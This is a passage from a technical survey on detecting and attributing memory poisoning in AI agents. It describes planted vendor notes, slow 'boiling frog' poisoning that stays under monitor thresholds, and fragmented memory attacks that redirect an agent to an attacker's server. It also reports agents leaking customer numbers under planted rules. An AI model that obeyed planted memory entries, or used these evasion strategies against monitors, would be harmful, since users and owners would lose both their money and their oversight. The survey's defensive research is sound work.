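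The suggested δ is 0.2. The theoretical bound then allows a false cut every five orders, but the bound is loose and the actual rate is far lower. At this setting, after 2,000 normal orders, ADWIN would typically detect a rise in the vendor's share from 20% to 30% within about 750 orders, or 38 days. An owner who wants a proven false alarm time of 10,000 orders has to set δ near 0.00005, which increases the delay to about 1,900 orders. CUSUM takes about 327 orders with the same guarantee, but it must be given the shares before and after the rise in advance.

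DDM needs a record of which answers were wrong, but users seldom tell an agent about its mistakes. ADWIN can use any score, such as whether an order went to the vendor, but someone has to choose a score that the attack will change. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores coding agents without needing correct answers. It compares the text of a session with sample texts of wanted and unwanted behavior, then subtracts one similarity from the other. Its accuracy depended more on the choice of sample texts than on which model measured similarity. Such a score would probably miss a preference for one paper vendor unless someone had written a sample text about it.

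### How a baseline absorbs an attack

When a spam filter's users change their minds about what counts as spam, the filter should discard what it learned before. DDM and ADWIN are both built for that purpose, and both fail badly if an attacker caused the change. DDM trains its replacement model on the data that arrived after the warning, which include the attacker's. ADWIN discards the record of normal behavior, so the planted behavior becomes the new baseline. An owner who dismisses the first alarm won't get another unless the behavior changes again.

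A slow attack may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the assistant places 600 orders a month, and the vendor's share of them starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point a month. The owner compares each month's share with a baseline, using thresholds high enough that fewer than one comparison in 3,000 gives a false alarm by chance. The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, between the monthly share and each of three baselines.

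| | Vendor's share | Gap from previous month | Gap from average of previous 12 months | Gap from frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Month 4 | 24% | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Month 8 | 28% | 1 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Month 12 | 32% | 1 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Month 20 | 40% | 1 | 6.5 | 20 |

If the monitor compares each month with the previous one, the gap never grows. After 20 months the vendor's share has doubled, and the monitor has only about an 8% chance of having raised any alarm. With a baseline frozen at the month before the rise began, it raises an alarm around month 8.

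The 12-month average triggers an alarm around month 9. Its threshold can be lower because an average over 7,200 orders varies less by chance. But the gap stops growing at 6.5 points, and for a vendor that gained only a quarter of a point a month, it would stop at about 1.6 points.

Alternatively, the owner can delay the updates and compare each month with the one nine months earlier. The gap then settles at nine times the monthly rise. Any such delay limits how fast the attacker can go without being detected, but the attacker can still stay below that limit.

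These defenses cause more alarms that turn out to be harmless. If the user legitimately moves business to the vendor and its share jumps to 30%, a comparison with the previous month shows a gap for only one month. With the frozen baseline, the monitor raises an alarm in about four months out of five until someone resets the baseline. With the nine-month delay, alarms continue at that rate for nine months. A frozen baseline also preserves any error in the original estimate. Running a fast and a slow baseline side by side adds a second comparison that can raise a false alarm by chance.

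An owner who resets the baseline after each harmless change has to decide which changes were harmless, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to help with. But the owner can't leave the baseline fixed either. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* reports that earlier tests, on data recorded at two different times from one industrial testbed, showed that drift can make a detector trained on the old data useless. Retraining solves that problem but gives an attacker a chance to poison the detector.

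Gama and colleagues describe a pair of models: a stable one that learns from a long history and a reactive one that learns from a short recent window. In the original design, the system replaces the stable model once the reactive one is clearly more accurate. A security monitor could instead keep both and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to investigate.

The reference can also be a set of facts. Lam and colleagues propose converting the agent's current memory and a ledger of true facts into numerical representations, then measuring memory drift as the distance between the two. The ledger resists poisoning only if someone keeps it up to date without relying on the agent's own notes.

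*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that fixed, growing and sliding baselines each miss some changes completely, and that combining detectors can leave fewer gaps. For example, a sliding baseline misses a cycle exactly as long as its window. The paper also uses this limitation to ignore harmless changes. In a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged the change in demand at weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged an actual leak. The owner of a purchasing assistant could likewise compare whole weeks to ignore the weekly pattern of orders.

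### Attacks on detectors that keep learning

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed how well slow poisoning can work against a detector that is regularly retrained. The detector monitored traffic on Abilene, an internet backbone network. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them as anomalous. An attacker who planned to flood one route first sent irregular extra traffic along it, so the detector learned that large swings on that route were normal.

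With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After the attacker had increased traffic on the route by an average of 10% for one week, the detector missed 24%. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from week to week, and after three weeks the detector missed 50%.

In a follow-up, *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) assumed that the operator removed all detected anomalies before each weekly retraining. This doesn't stop a gradual attack, because each week's addition is small enough to pass as normal. Their defense replaced variance with a median-based measure of spread, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and used a new alarm threshold. Under moderate poisoning, the original detector was close to random guessing, while the new one remained far more accurate. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally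 well.

The median helps only while the hostile data are a minority. If a planted note makes the agent order all its paper from one vendor, most of the recent paper orders will be hostile data after a few weeks, and the median will move too.

An attacker's progress also depends on how quickly the monitor discounts old observations. Suppose a monitor accepts any observation within a distance *r* of the average so far, then includes it in the average. The attacker keeps adding observations at the edge of that range. If all *n* past observations count equally, the next one moves the average by about *r*/*n*, a step that shrinks as *n* grows. To move the average by a distance *d*, the attacker has to increase the total number of observations from *n* to about *n* e^(*d*/*r*). Starting from 1,000 observations, a move of 3*r* takes about 19,000 hostile ones, ignoring any normal ones that arrive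 meanwhile. If the monitor instead gives every new observation a fixed weight of one thousandth, about 3,000 are enough. But equal weighting also makes the baseline slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derived limits on what an attacker can achieve against this kind of monitor. An unconstrained attacker can poison the monitor, but suitable constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the data, can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. An owner could similarly limit how much any one outside source can contribute to an agent's memory. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that neural-network detectors for industrial plants can also be poisoned as they retrain, though they seem more robust than detectors in other fields.

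### Valid and adversarial drift

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) comes closest to the question of how to tell an attack from ordinary change. It distinguishes valid drift, which a model should follow, from adversarial drift, which an attacker fakes. Fake drift can make a model adapt when nothing has changed, or slow its adaptation to a real change. It can also waste the time of the people who label data, because the fake examples look new and worth checking. An attacker could similarly waste the time of an agent's owner with a stream of suspicious but harmless memory entries.

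The researchers tested five standard detectors and one of their own on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. The detectors signalled when a classifier should retrain. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 batches of 250 artificial examples, each batch forming a consistent but false pattern.

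With 5% or 10% wrong labels, all the detectors performed acceptably. At higher rates, the five standard detectors began to fail, and on many streams the classifier's accuracy approached that of random guessing. The consistent batches did more damage with much less data. A hundred of them contain 25,000 examples in total, about 2.5% of a stream of one million. With that many, the classifier ended up doing worse than random guessing with all five standard detectors.

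Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the stream and measures how badly it reconstructs new examples. One added mechanism, which reduces the influence of extreme examples, helped more against wrong labels. Another, which switches off inputs that look corrupted, helped more against false patterns. With both mechanisms, the detector did best on all 12 streams, even when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. The summary scores make it hard to judge the size of its lead, because the paper defines them as performance loss but treats higher values as better. The new detector also does better on the accuracy curves.

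The experiment measured the classifier's accuracy but not whether the detector correctly identified individual drifts as valid or adversarial. The attacks came from random label changes and data generators, so no attacker adjusted them to fool the new detector.

Korycki and Krawczyk's method also assumes that valid drift will become more and more common in the stream, while hostile examples remain a small and perhaps periodic part of it. Memory poisoning can reverse this pattern, because a single planted note can change every related action from then on. Its effects are then consistent and lasting, like those of valid drift. A user's real but rare preference, such as the December gifts, would look more like the attack.

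### Explaining a detected drift

An alarm is more useful if the owner can learn what changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, describes a general approach called model-based drift explanation. The owner trains a model to predict when an observation was made, for example whether an order came before or after the alarm. If the model can do this better than chance, something in the orders has changed, and standard methods for explaining a model's predictions show which features it relied on. For the purchasing assistant, the model might have relied on the combination of printer paper and one vendor.

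*Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020) explains a drift through typical examples and what would have to change for them to fit the old pattern. The owner might see a recent order for paper next to the most similar order that would have fitted the old pattern, which differs only in the vendor. A busy owner can understand such a pair more easily than a list of statistics.

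These explanations describe the change without identifying its cause. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) calls work on causal explanations "very limited". It mentions a few earlier proposals that build one diagram of cause and effect from the data before a drift and another from the data after it. Comparing the diagrams might show that the choice of vendor used to depend on price and no longer does. But the diagrams can include only what the owner has recorded, and a log of products, prices and vendors contains no information about the agent's memory.

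The owner could log which memory entries the agent retrieved for each order. A model trained to tell old orders from new ones might then rely on a particular entry, which would give an investigator somewhere to start. But the model would rely on the same entry whether the vendor had planted it or the user had dictated it.

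## Can behavior alone show which kind of change has occurred?

Behavior can show what caused a change only if different causes affect behavior differently. If a user's new preference and a planted note lead to exactly the same orders, no amount of data on those orders will show which one was the cause. Even when the effects differ slightly, identifying the cause can take much longer than detecting the change. In the example worked out below, a monitor needs about 15 observations to detect an attack and about 37 to tell it from a harmless change.

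### Raising an alarm and naming the cause

*Sequential change diagnosis* is the statistical theory of how to detect a change soon after it occurs and correctly identify its type. A monitor starts with a model of normal behavior and a list of possible changes. In 1995, Igor Nikiforov proposed the first method that needs no prior odds for when a change will occur. In 2008, Dayanik and colleagues worked out the best possible rule for cases where those odds are known, though computing it can be very demanding.

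Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, set two limits for such a monitor. One is the usual false alarm time γ. The other caps the probability of *false isolation*, a correct alarm that names the wrong cause. False isolation can do as much damage as a miss. If a vendor has planted a note and the monitor promptly raises an alarm but labels the change "new preference", the owner will accept the change and reset the baseline.

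Suppose the monitor gives each of the purchasing assistant's orders two scores. The first measures how strongly the order favors the vendor, and the second measures how far the price lies above the cheapest offer. In normal operation, the scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmless change, such as a new preference, moves the averages to (1, 0), because the user still wants a good price. An attack moves them to (1, 0.5).

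For such scores, *D* is half the squared distance between the averages:

$$D_{\text{attack vs. normal}} = \frac{1^2 + 0.5^2}{2} = 0.625, \qquad D_{\text{attack vs. harmless}} = \frac{0^2 + 0.5^2}{2} = 0.125.$$

With γ at 10,000, detecting the attack takes about (ln 10,000)/0.625, or 15 observations. Separating it from the harmless change with a 1% chance of error takes about (ln 100)/0.125, or 37. The same observations count toward both tasks, so the whole diagnosis takes about 37 observations rather than the sum of 52. Warner and Fellouris prove that, for high thresholds, the average delay is at most about the longer of the two times. The figure of 37 is a slight underestimate because it assumes the monitor knows which observations came after the change.

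A monitor that classified the cause at the moment of detection would often be wrong. After 15 observations of the attack, the harmless change still fits the data better than the attack does about one time in six.

The time needed to separate the causes depends entirely on the price score, since both causes have the same effect on the other one.

| Attack's effect on the price score | Observations to detect the attack | Observations to separate it from the harmless change |
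|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 920 |
| 0 | 18 | no number is enough |

Halving the effect quadruples the time needed to distinguish conditioning from drift but hardly delays detection. The attacker also has some control over the effect. For example, a vendor could plant a note telling the assistant to prefer that vendor "when prices are equal", which would leave the price score unchanged. The monitor would still raise an alarm on time, but its data would not show the cause.

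The theory also assumes that the owner can list every possible change and knows the exact effect of each. An attack that isn't on the list will get the label of the listed change it most resembles.

### How the wrong cause gets the blame

The simplest monitor for this task runs one CUSUM for each possible cause and names the cause whose total reaches the threshold first. It is popular because it takes little computation. *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2023) explains when it fails.

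After an attack, the CUSUM for the attack rises by an average of 0.625 per observation. The CUSUM for the harmless change also rises, by an average of 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5, because behavior after the attack is much more similar to the harmless change than to normal behavior. They take an average of about 15 and 18 observations to reach a threshold of 9.2, so which one reaches it first often depends on chance.

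Warner and Fellouris prove that, under some technical conditions, the chance of naming the wrong cause falls exponentially as the threshold rises if the true change is closer to normal behavior than to that wrong cause. If the true change is equally close to both, their bound on that chance falls only in proportion to one over the threshold. They give no bound for a true change that is closer to the wrong cause, as the attack is here.

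They also simulated three signals, two of which changed at the same moment. Of the three wrong answers they tracked, the monitor most often gave the one that said only one signal had changed. A monitor could easily make the same mistake with an attack that changes behavior in every way a new preference would, plus a little more.

Old data can also mislead a monitor that compares the causes directly. In the example, normal orders look more like the harmless change than like the attack, because the harmless change leaves the price score unaffected. Each normal order therefore adds 0.125 on average to the evidence for "harmless" over "attack", although neither has happened yet. This error grows with the number of normal orders. After 1,000 of them, the evidence favors the harmless change by 125, and the attack would have to continue for another 1,000 orders to cancel this out. The monitor would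 have wrongly identified the harmless change as the cause long before then.

The published Matrix CuSum method has this flaw. Warner and Fellouris tested it in 2022 on two signals, either or both of which could change, allowing one false alarm every 100 observations. In the worst case, it identified the wrong cause nearly every time, even when they allowed a much longer delay. Their own version discards the comparison between causes whenever the CUSUM for the cause in question returns to zero, which removes most of the data from before the change. In the worst case, it identified the wrong cause not much more than 20% of the time, even with a tight limit on delay. The simple monitor with one CUSUM per cause did about as well or slightly worse.

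### Ignoring a harmless change

An owner might be content with a monitor that raises an alarm only for an attack. Lau and Tay (2019) study this version of the problem in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*. Their example is an electric motor whose vibrations change when its load changes and also when a bearing fails. The monitor should detect the bearing failure, called the *critical change*, and ignore the change in load, called the *nuisance change*, which may come before the failure, after it or not at all.

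Their monitor raises an alarm only when a failure explains the recent data much better than any failure-free history, including one in which the load changed. There are two states with a failure, one for each load, and two without. Pairing each failure state with each failure-free state gives four values of *D*, and the delay depends on the smallest.

In the purchasing example, suppose that an attack and a new preference together move the scores to (2, 0.5). The smallest *D* is then 0.125, between the attack and the harmless change. To guarantee a false alarm time of 10,000 observations, the monitor needs about 79 observations to detect the attack, compared with 15 for a monitor that reacts to both kinds of change. This is more than the 37 calculated earlier because the 1% error rate used there applies to a single decision, while this monitor has to avoid false alarms for thousands of orders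 after the user's preference has changed. Lau and Tay's proof that their method is the best possible for rare false alarms requires that the critical change not resemble the nuisance change too closely, and this example doesn't meet that condition.

A simpler approach is to watch for the nuisance change first and, once it appears, for a critical change on top of it. Lau and Tay show that this can fail completely. If the failure resembles a change in load, the monitor records it as one and misses the failure, because no second shift follows. The monitor would miss the attack in the purchasing example in the same way.

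The new method was only one to four samples faster than simpler ones on recordings from a real motor, because healthy and faulty bearings vibrate so differently. Lau and Tay had first fitted a model to recordings from each of the four states. An engineer can get such recordings by damaging a bearing on purpose. The owner of an assistant could similarly plant notes in a copy of its memory, but would learn only about attacks that someone had thought of.

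### Can the logs of two causes be identical?

Ahad and colleagues, in their study of planted policy documents, argue that some causes are impossible to separate even in principle. They compare an agent that has a planted document in its memory with one that has a clean memory but runs on a *misaligned* model, meaning one with harmful tendencies of its own. By their theorem, for any series of session logs from the first agent, a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce an identical series. They conclude that no audit of the model can separate the two, whether it tests the model with difficult requests, inspects its internal activity or retrains it.

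In their proof, Ahad and colleagues construct the second agent from the first. The first agent puts customer numbers in its reports because a planted document contains an instruction to do so. To make the second, they replace the document with harmless filler that the agent retrieves just as often, and suppose that someone has trained the model to include the numbers at the same rate as before. The reports now match and the safety filters find nothing in either case, so Ahad and colleagues conclude that the logs match as well.

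However, the logs in their proof include the text that the agent retrieved, so they differ: one contains the planted document and the other contains filler. An auditor might not recognize the document as hostile, but could see its instruction to include customer numbers. In most of the successful attacks, the agent even cited the planted rule in its written reasoning. If the logs leave out the retrieved text and the reasoning, the theorem holds, but it then shows little more than that two causes can have the same effect. This case is the bottom row of the table above, where *D* between the causes is zero.

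The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor who can run the model without the suspect memory. Given the same tasks and a clean memory, the model from the poisoned agent should stop including customer numbers, while the misaligned model would keep including them. Ahad and colleagues used a version of this test, removing memory entries and rerunning the agents, and found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases.

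An experiment meant to support the theorem took 64 cases in which a planted document had done harm and applied three published methods for tracing failures from logs.

| How the method reads the log | Blamed the model | Blamed the memory | Called the memory ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By binary search | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's summary says that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. The test also can't show whether any of the methods can distinguish the two causes, because memory was the actual cause in every case. A method could have scored 100% by always answering "memory" or zero by always answering "model".

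Ahad and colleagues report that the binary search did far worse than the 53.5% accuracy these methods reach on ordinary failures, and they put the probability that the gap is due to chance at about 5 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The 53.5% figure comes from a benchmark that asks which of several agents caused a failure, so it is a poor baseline for a choice between model and memory. Still, the results show that an owner who relies on these tools could easily retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it.

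### A reference that only one cause can affect

The owner can tell which cause is responsible if they can find a signal that one cause affects and the others can't. Li, for example, has the judge (the language model that assigns the scores) keep rescoring human-labeled examples, called *anchors*, whose scores don't depend on the product. Li uses them to decide whether a fall in an AI product's scores comes from a worse product or a stricter judge.

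Two of the betting monitors described earlier run side by side. One tests whether the product's scores have fallen below normal, and the other tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors has changed. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of items afterward, the rule attributes the change to the judge. This waiting period gives the anchor monitor time to detect a change that the product monitor detected first. When only the product has changed, the probability that the rule ever attributes the change to the judge is at most 10%, regardless of how long the monitors run or how long the waiting period is.

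Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 scored items, with the change at item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. The table gives the results of 60 runs on answers from AI assistants, with an artificially stricter judge and a waiting period of 50 items.

| What had changed | No alarm | Product blamed | Judge blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the product | 17 | 41 | 2 |
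| Only the judge | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The rule rarely identified the wrong cause, but it missed more than a quarter of the real declines in the product. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, it detected 56 of 60 declines but misattributed 5 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

Many teams compare the judge's recent gap with its old one after every new observation, using a standard test with a 5% error rate. Because it repeats the test so often, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's anchor monitor.

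The anchors work only if they reveal a change in the judge before it sets off the product monitor, or soon after. With 50 anchors instead of 200, and one rescored every 20 items, the product monitor raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchors revealed the change. The rule then misclassified the change as a product change in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A sensitive monitor with a weak reference can therefore be worse than a slower one, because it leads to the wrong conclusion sooner.

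A longer waiting period helps. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, with or without a decline in the product, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs when the waiting period was 50 items and in 10 when it was 300. For the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered the scores more, the errors fell from 5 to none.

The perfect result for the judge's silent version upgrade is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new version gave mostly higher scores and the product monitor reacts only to lower ones. The monitor was therefore unlikely to flag the product anyway. A correct result still required the anchors to detect the upgrade, which they did in all 60 runs with the larger set but in only 4 with the smaller one.

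Li's rule has another weakness, which matters more for security than for quality control. When both the product and the judge have changed, the rule attributes the change to the judge by design, since the product's scores are no longer reliable. An attack that coincides with an upgrade of the judge would be mistaken for a problem with the judge until the owner built a new baseline.

### Anchors for an agent with memory

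The owner can use the fixed daily tasks suggested earlier as similar references for the purchasing assistant by giving them to two copies of it, one with its current memory and one with a clean memory that never changes. The table lists which causes can affect each signal.

| Signal | New model | New tasks | User's new preference | Distorted summary | Planted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's real orders | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
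| Fixed tasks with current memory | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed tasks with clean memory | yes | no | no | no | no |

If the results change even with the clean memory, the model or the software around it has changed. If they change only with the current memory, the memory is the cause. If they change with neither copy but the real orders do change, the mix of tasks is probably the reason, as long as the fixed tasks cover the products in question.

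The last three columns of the table are identical because all three causes act through the memory, so their effects disappear when the memory is clean. To tell these causes apart, the owner needs a signal that only some of them can affect.

The user's own requests are one candidate. Suppose that 2% of requests normally mention the vendor by name, and that a user who had come to prefer it would mention it in 10%. A distorted summary or a planted note would leave the share at 2%. By the same calculation as before, with a 1% chance of error, it takes about 55 requests to recognize that the user's preference has changed and about 90 to rule out such a change. Both are far fewer than the 327 orders it takes to detect the vendor's share rising from 20% to 30%, so the owner could have the answer by the time that rise is detected.

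This works only for users who say what they want. Someone who mentioned the new preference once and never brought it up again would look the same as someone who never had it. Even if the result clearly showed that the user hadn't asked for the change, the owner still wouldn't know whether the vendor had planted the note or the assistant's own summaries had produced it.

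## Can removing a memory and rerunning the agent find the cause?

If the purchasing assistant favors the vendor with its current memory but not with a clean one, something in the memory is causing it. The owner can look for the entry by neutralizing one at a time and rerunning the agent from the same point, a method called *counterfactual replay*. In tests with planted memories, this method has often found the right entry. But a preference the user dictated changes the assistant's orders just as a planted note does, so finding the entry that caused the behavior doesn't show whether anyone meant harm.

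### One order, run twice

Suppose the assistant has just ordered printer paper from the vendor, although a competitor was cheaper. Before ordering, it retrieved four memory entries: the delivery address, a request for recycled paper, a note that this vendor is the preferred supplier, and a record of a competitor's late delivery. The owner can test the note in four steps:

1. Restore the situation just before the order, including the user's request, the conversation so far and the prices in the catalog.
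2. Run the assistant from there with all four entries.
3. Go back to the same point, neutralize the note and run the assistant again, with the same model version, tools and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices).
4. Compare the two orders and their consequences.

If the agent now orders the paper from the cheaper competitor, the note caused its earlier choice. The owner then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other three entries.

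An owner can neutralize an entry by deleting it or rewriting it. Deletion is simpler, but the agent's search may then return another entry in its place, so the rerun differs from the original run in both the entry removed and the entry added. Rewriting avoids this, but someone has to decide which words to take out.

Replay is an experiment, unlike methods that trace failures by reading logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for such experiments. Pan and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an agent that books flights. One of its memories looks suspicious by several statistical measures but is harmless, while a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the payment to an attacker. Only neutralizing the routine-looking memory stops the theft.

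Other researchers apply the same idea to an agent's steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) regenerates a step with the model's usual randomness and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

In the purchasing example, if the note raises the vendor's share from 20% to 30%, it decides only about one order in ten, so most replays will show no change. With independent runs, the owner would need about 290 orders in each branch for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the shared seed made both branches agree on every order the note doesn't affect, about 80 pairs would be enough. Real agents won't agree that consistently, because any change to the context can alter the model's later choices.

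### Predicting the result of a replay

Replay is too slow to run before every action, so Pan and colleagues use it to train a faster detector, DriftGuard. They have a language model rewrite each retrieved memory to remove any harmful instruction, and they record which of four possible events occur in the replay.

| Event | What replay has to show | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | The next action uses a different tool, different details or a different order of calls | The order goes to another vendor |
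| Attack removal | The attack succeeds only with the original memory | The vendor that planted the note no longer gets the order |
| Violation removal | The agent breaks a rule only with the original memory | The assistant no longer skips a required price check |
| Task recovery | The task succeeds only with the rewritten memory | The assistant now stays within the budget |

DriftGuard counts the last three events only when they indicate that the memory was harmful. If rewriting a memory makes a successful task fail, the memory was useful, so DriftGuard doesn't record task recovery.

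Pan and colleagues run each comparison three times and record an event if it occurs at least twice. In one test, going from one replay to three improved the detector slightly, and further replays didn't help. This majority vote works best for memories that nearly always have an effect. Without the vendor's note, about one in three of the vendor's orders would go to other vendors. If the three replays varied independently, the vote would record that change only about a quarter of the time.

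They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four events from the task, its history so far and the retrieved memories, all of which are known before the action. A memory's risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities.

The next table gives the results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The MINJA results come from an agent that works with medical records, and the AgentPoison results come from one that plans driving. "Culprits" are the memories that replay had linked to harmful drift. The best prompted model was Claude Opus 5, which received a few solved examples but no training on the task.

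| Benchmark | Culprits among candidate memories | Average precision: DriftGuard | Average precision: best prompted model | Culprits found at a 10% false-positive rate: DriftGuard | Culprits found at a 10% false-positive rate: best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 55% | 40% |

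*Average precision* measures how well a detector ranks the culprits above the harmless memories. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of memories that are culprits. DriftGuard's 0.24 on MPBench is therefore almost six times the chance score, but far from reliable. Even on MINJA, where it found 67% of the culprits, about two thirds of the memories it flagged would be harmless, because harmless memories are much more common.

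DriftGuard's average precision on MPBench fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when it was run without the task's history. A filter that reads only the memory entry and the task lacks that history.

These scores measure how well DriftGuard predicts the outcome of a replay. They don't test whether replay identifies the right memory as the cause, because the answers used for scoring also came from replay.

### Defending an agent while it works

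Pan and colleagues also tested DriftGuard as a live defense, in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites each flagged memory before the agent uses it. They tried three kinds of attack on three benchmarks, for nine combinations in total. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases, depending on the combination. DriftGuard reduced the success rate to between 3% and 6%, while the best competing defense reduced it to between 7% and 14%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks in all nine combinations. The largest gain was in a test with dormant planted memories, where task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%.

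DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting memories. Running the replays directly took roughly 20 times as long.

The researchers tested DriftGuard only on agents under attack, so the results don't show how much useful memory it would alter in ordinary use. That could matter because they set it to rewrite any memory with a predicted risk above a threshold of 3% to 9%, depending on the benchmark. When they lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything, task success collapsed. They also caution that the rewriting may not be safe with unfamiliar attacks or in other fields.

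### Searching the memory after harm

An owner who already knows that something went wrong has more time and can run the replays themselves. Counterfactual Composition Testing, the version by Ahad and colleagues, first runs the agents three times with the full memory. If the forbidden detail, such as a customer number, appears in at least two runs, it removes the most frequently retrieved entry and runs the agents three more times. If the harm persists, it puts the entry back and removes the next one.

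It succeeded in 21 of 24 usable attacks, a detection rate of 87.5%. A forensic tool that judges documents by their content found none of the planted documents. In a twenty-fifth attack, the harm didn't recur when the researchers reran the agents, so there was nothing to trace. OpenAI also had difficulty reproducing its models' odd summaries.

The procedure also raised no false alarms in 14 benign cases, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. At that rate, 14 cases would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the 25 attacks reuse just eight planted documents on three models.

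Ahad and colleagues ran the experiment six times, making changes along the way, and reported the first run that met all their targets. The second and fourth runs each had one false alarm in 14 cases. In each run, the procedure found between 76% and 84% of the 25 attacks. The procedure stops if the agents do no harm at the start, so a benign case without a violation tests only its first step.

The three missed attacks all involved medical records and the model gpt-oss-20b. The model kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed, apparently because of the clinical vocabulary in its accumulated notes. Ahad and colleagues attribute the misses to the model rather than the method, but an owner still wouldn't know what caused the behavior.

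Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a second clue. For every harmful event in the log, they remove each retrieved memory in turn and measure how much the harm falls:

$$\text{influence of } m = \text{harm with } m - \text{harm without } m$$

The audit adds up each memory's influence over all the events and combines the total with a score for how strongly the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

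The method was tested on two GPT-4o agents. In a question-answering agent, planted records shifted the answer letters whenever a question contained the word "food." In a shopping agent, planted records redirected searches for toothbrushes to one particular product. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after each kind of audit.

| Audit | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
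| None | 70% | 83% |
| Deleting the same number of memories at random | 74% | 87% |
| Replay alone | 32% | 48% |
| Contradictions alone | 46% | 47% |
| Replay and contradictions | 0% | 0% |

Replay alone left many attacks working, while the combination stopped them all. Tan and colleagues got that result by giving replay 60% of the weight. At 40% or 80%, roughly a third of the attacks still succeeded. They also tested the cleaned memory on the same tasks they had used for the audit, so it might do worse on new tasks.

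The method works only if the owner has noticed the harm and can reconstruct which memories the agent retrieved, so it can't be used to investigate attacks that nobody notices.

### Memories that act together

Removing one memory at a time can fail when several memories have the same effect. Suppose the vendor's note exists in two copies, and either is enough to make the agent order from that vendor. If the owner deletes one copy and reruns the agent, the order doesn't change, so that copy appears not to be the cause. The same thing happens if the owner restores it and deletes the other.

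The opposite case is easier. If the harm requires two memories together, removing either one stops it.

| How memories A and B cause harm | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm stops |
| Both are necessary | Harm stops | Harm stops | Harm stops |

MemAudit failed once the memory contained enough planted copies. In the question-answering test with GPT-4o, it stopped every attack when up to 20% of the memories were planted, but 60% of attacks succeeded at 25% and 90% at 50%. The failure was just as sudden with the shopping agent, where no attacks succeeded at 15% but 87% did at 24%. When planted memories are common, another can take the place of the one removed for a replay, and they no longer stand out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole memory in such cases.

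Because agents copy planted content into new entries, an owner who waits months before investigating may find many entries that support the same behavior.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack made of harmless-looking fragments. It uses three remarks: the company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one is at a certain address. The address belongs to the attacker. None of the remarks contains an order, but together they direct the agent to the attacker's server.

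MemPoison is a benchmark of 1,227 test cases, and its creators used replay to study how such attacks work. They scored how closely an agent's answer matched the one the attacker wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing a pair of fragments lowered the score by 0.48 on average. They also calculated an interaction score:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect of removing A} + \text{effect of removing B} - \text{effect of removing both}$$

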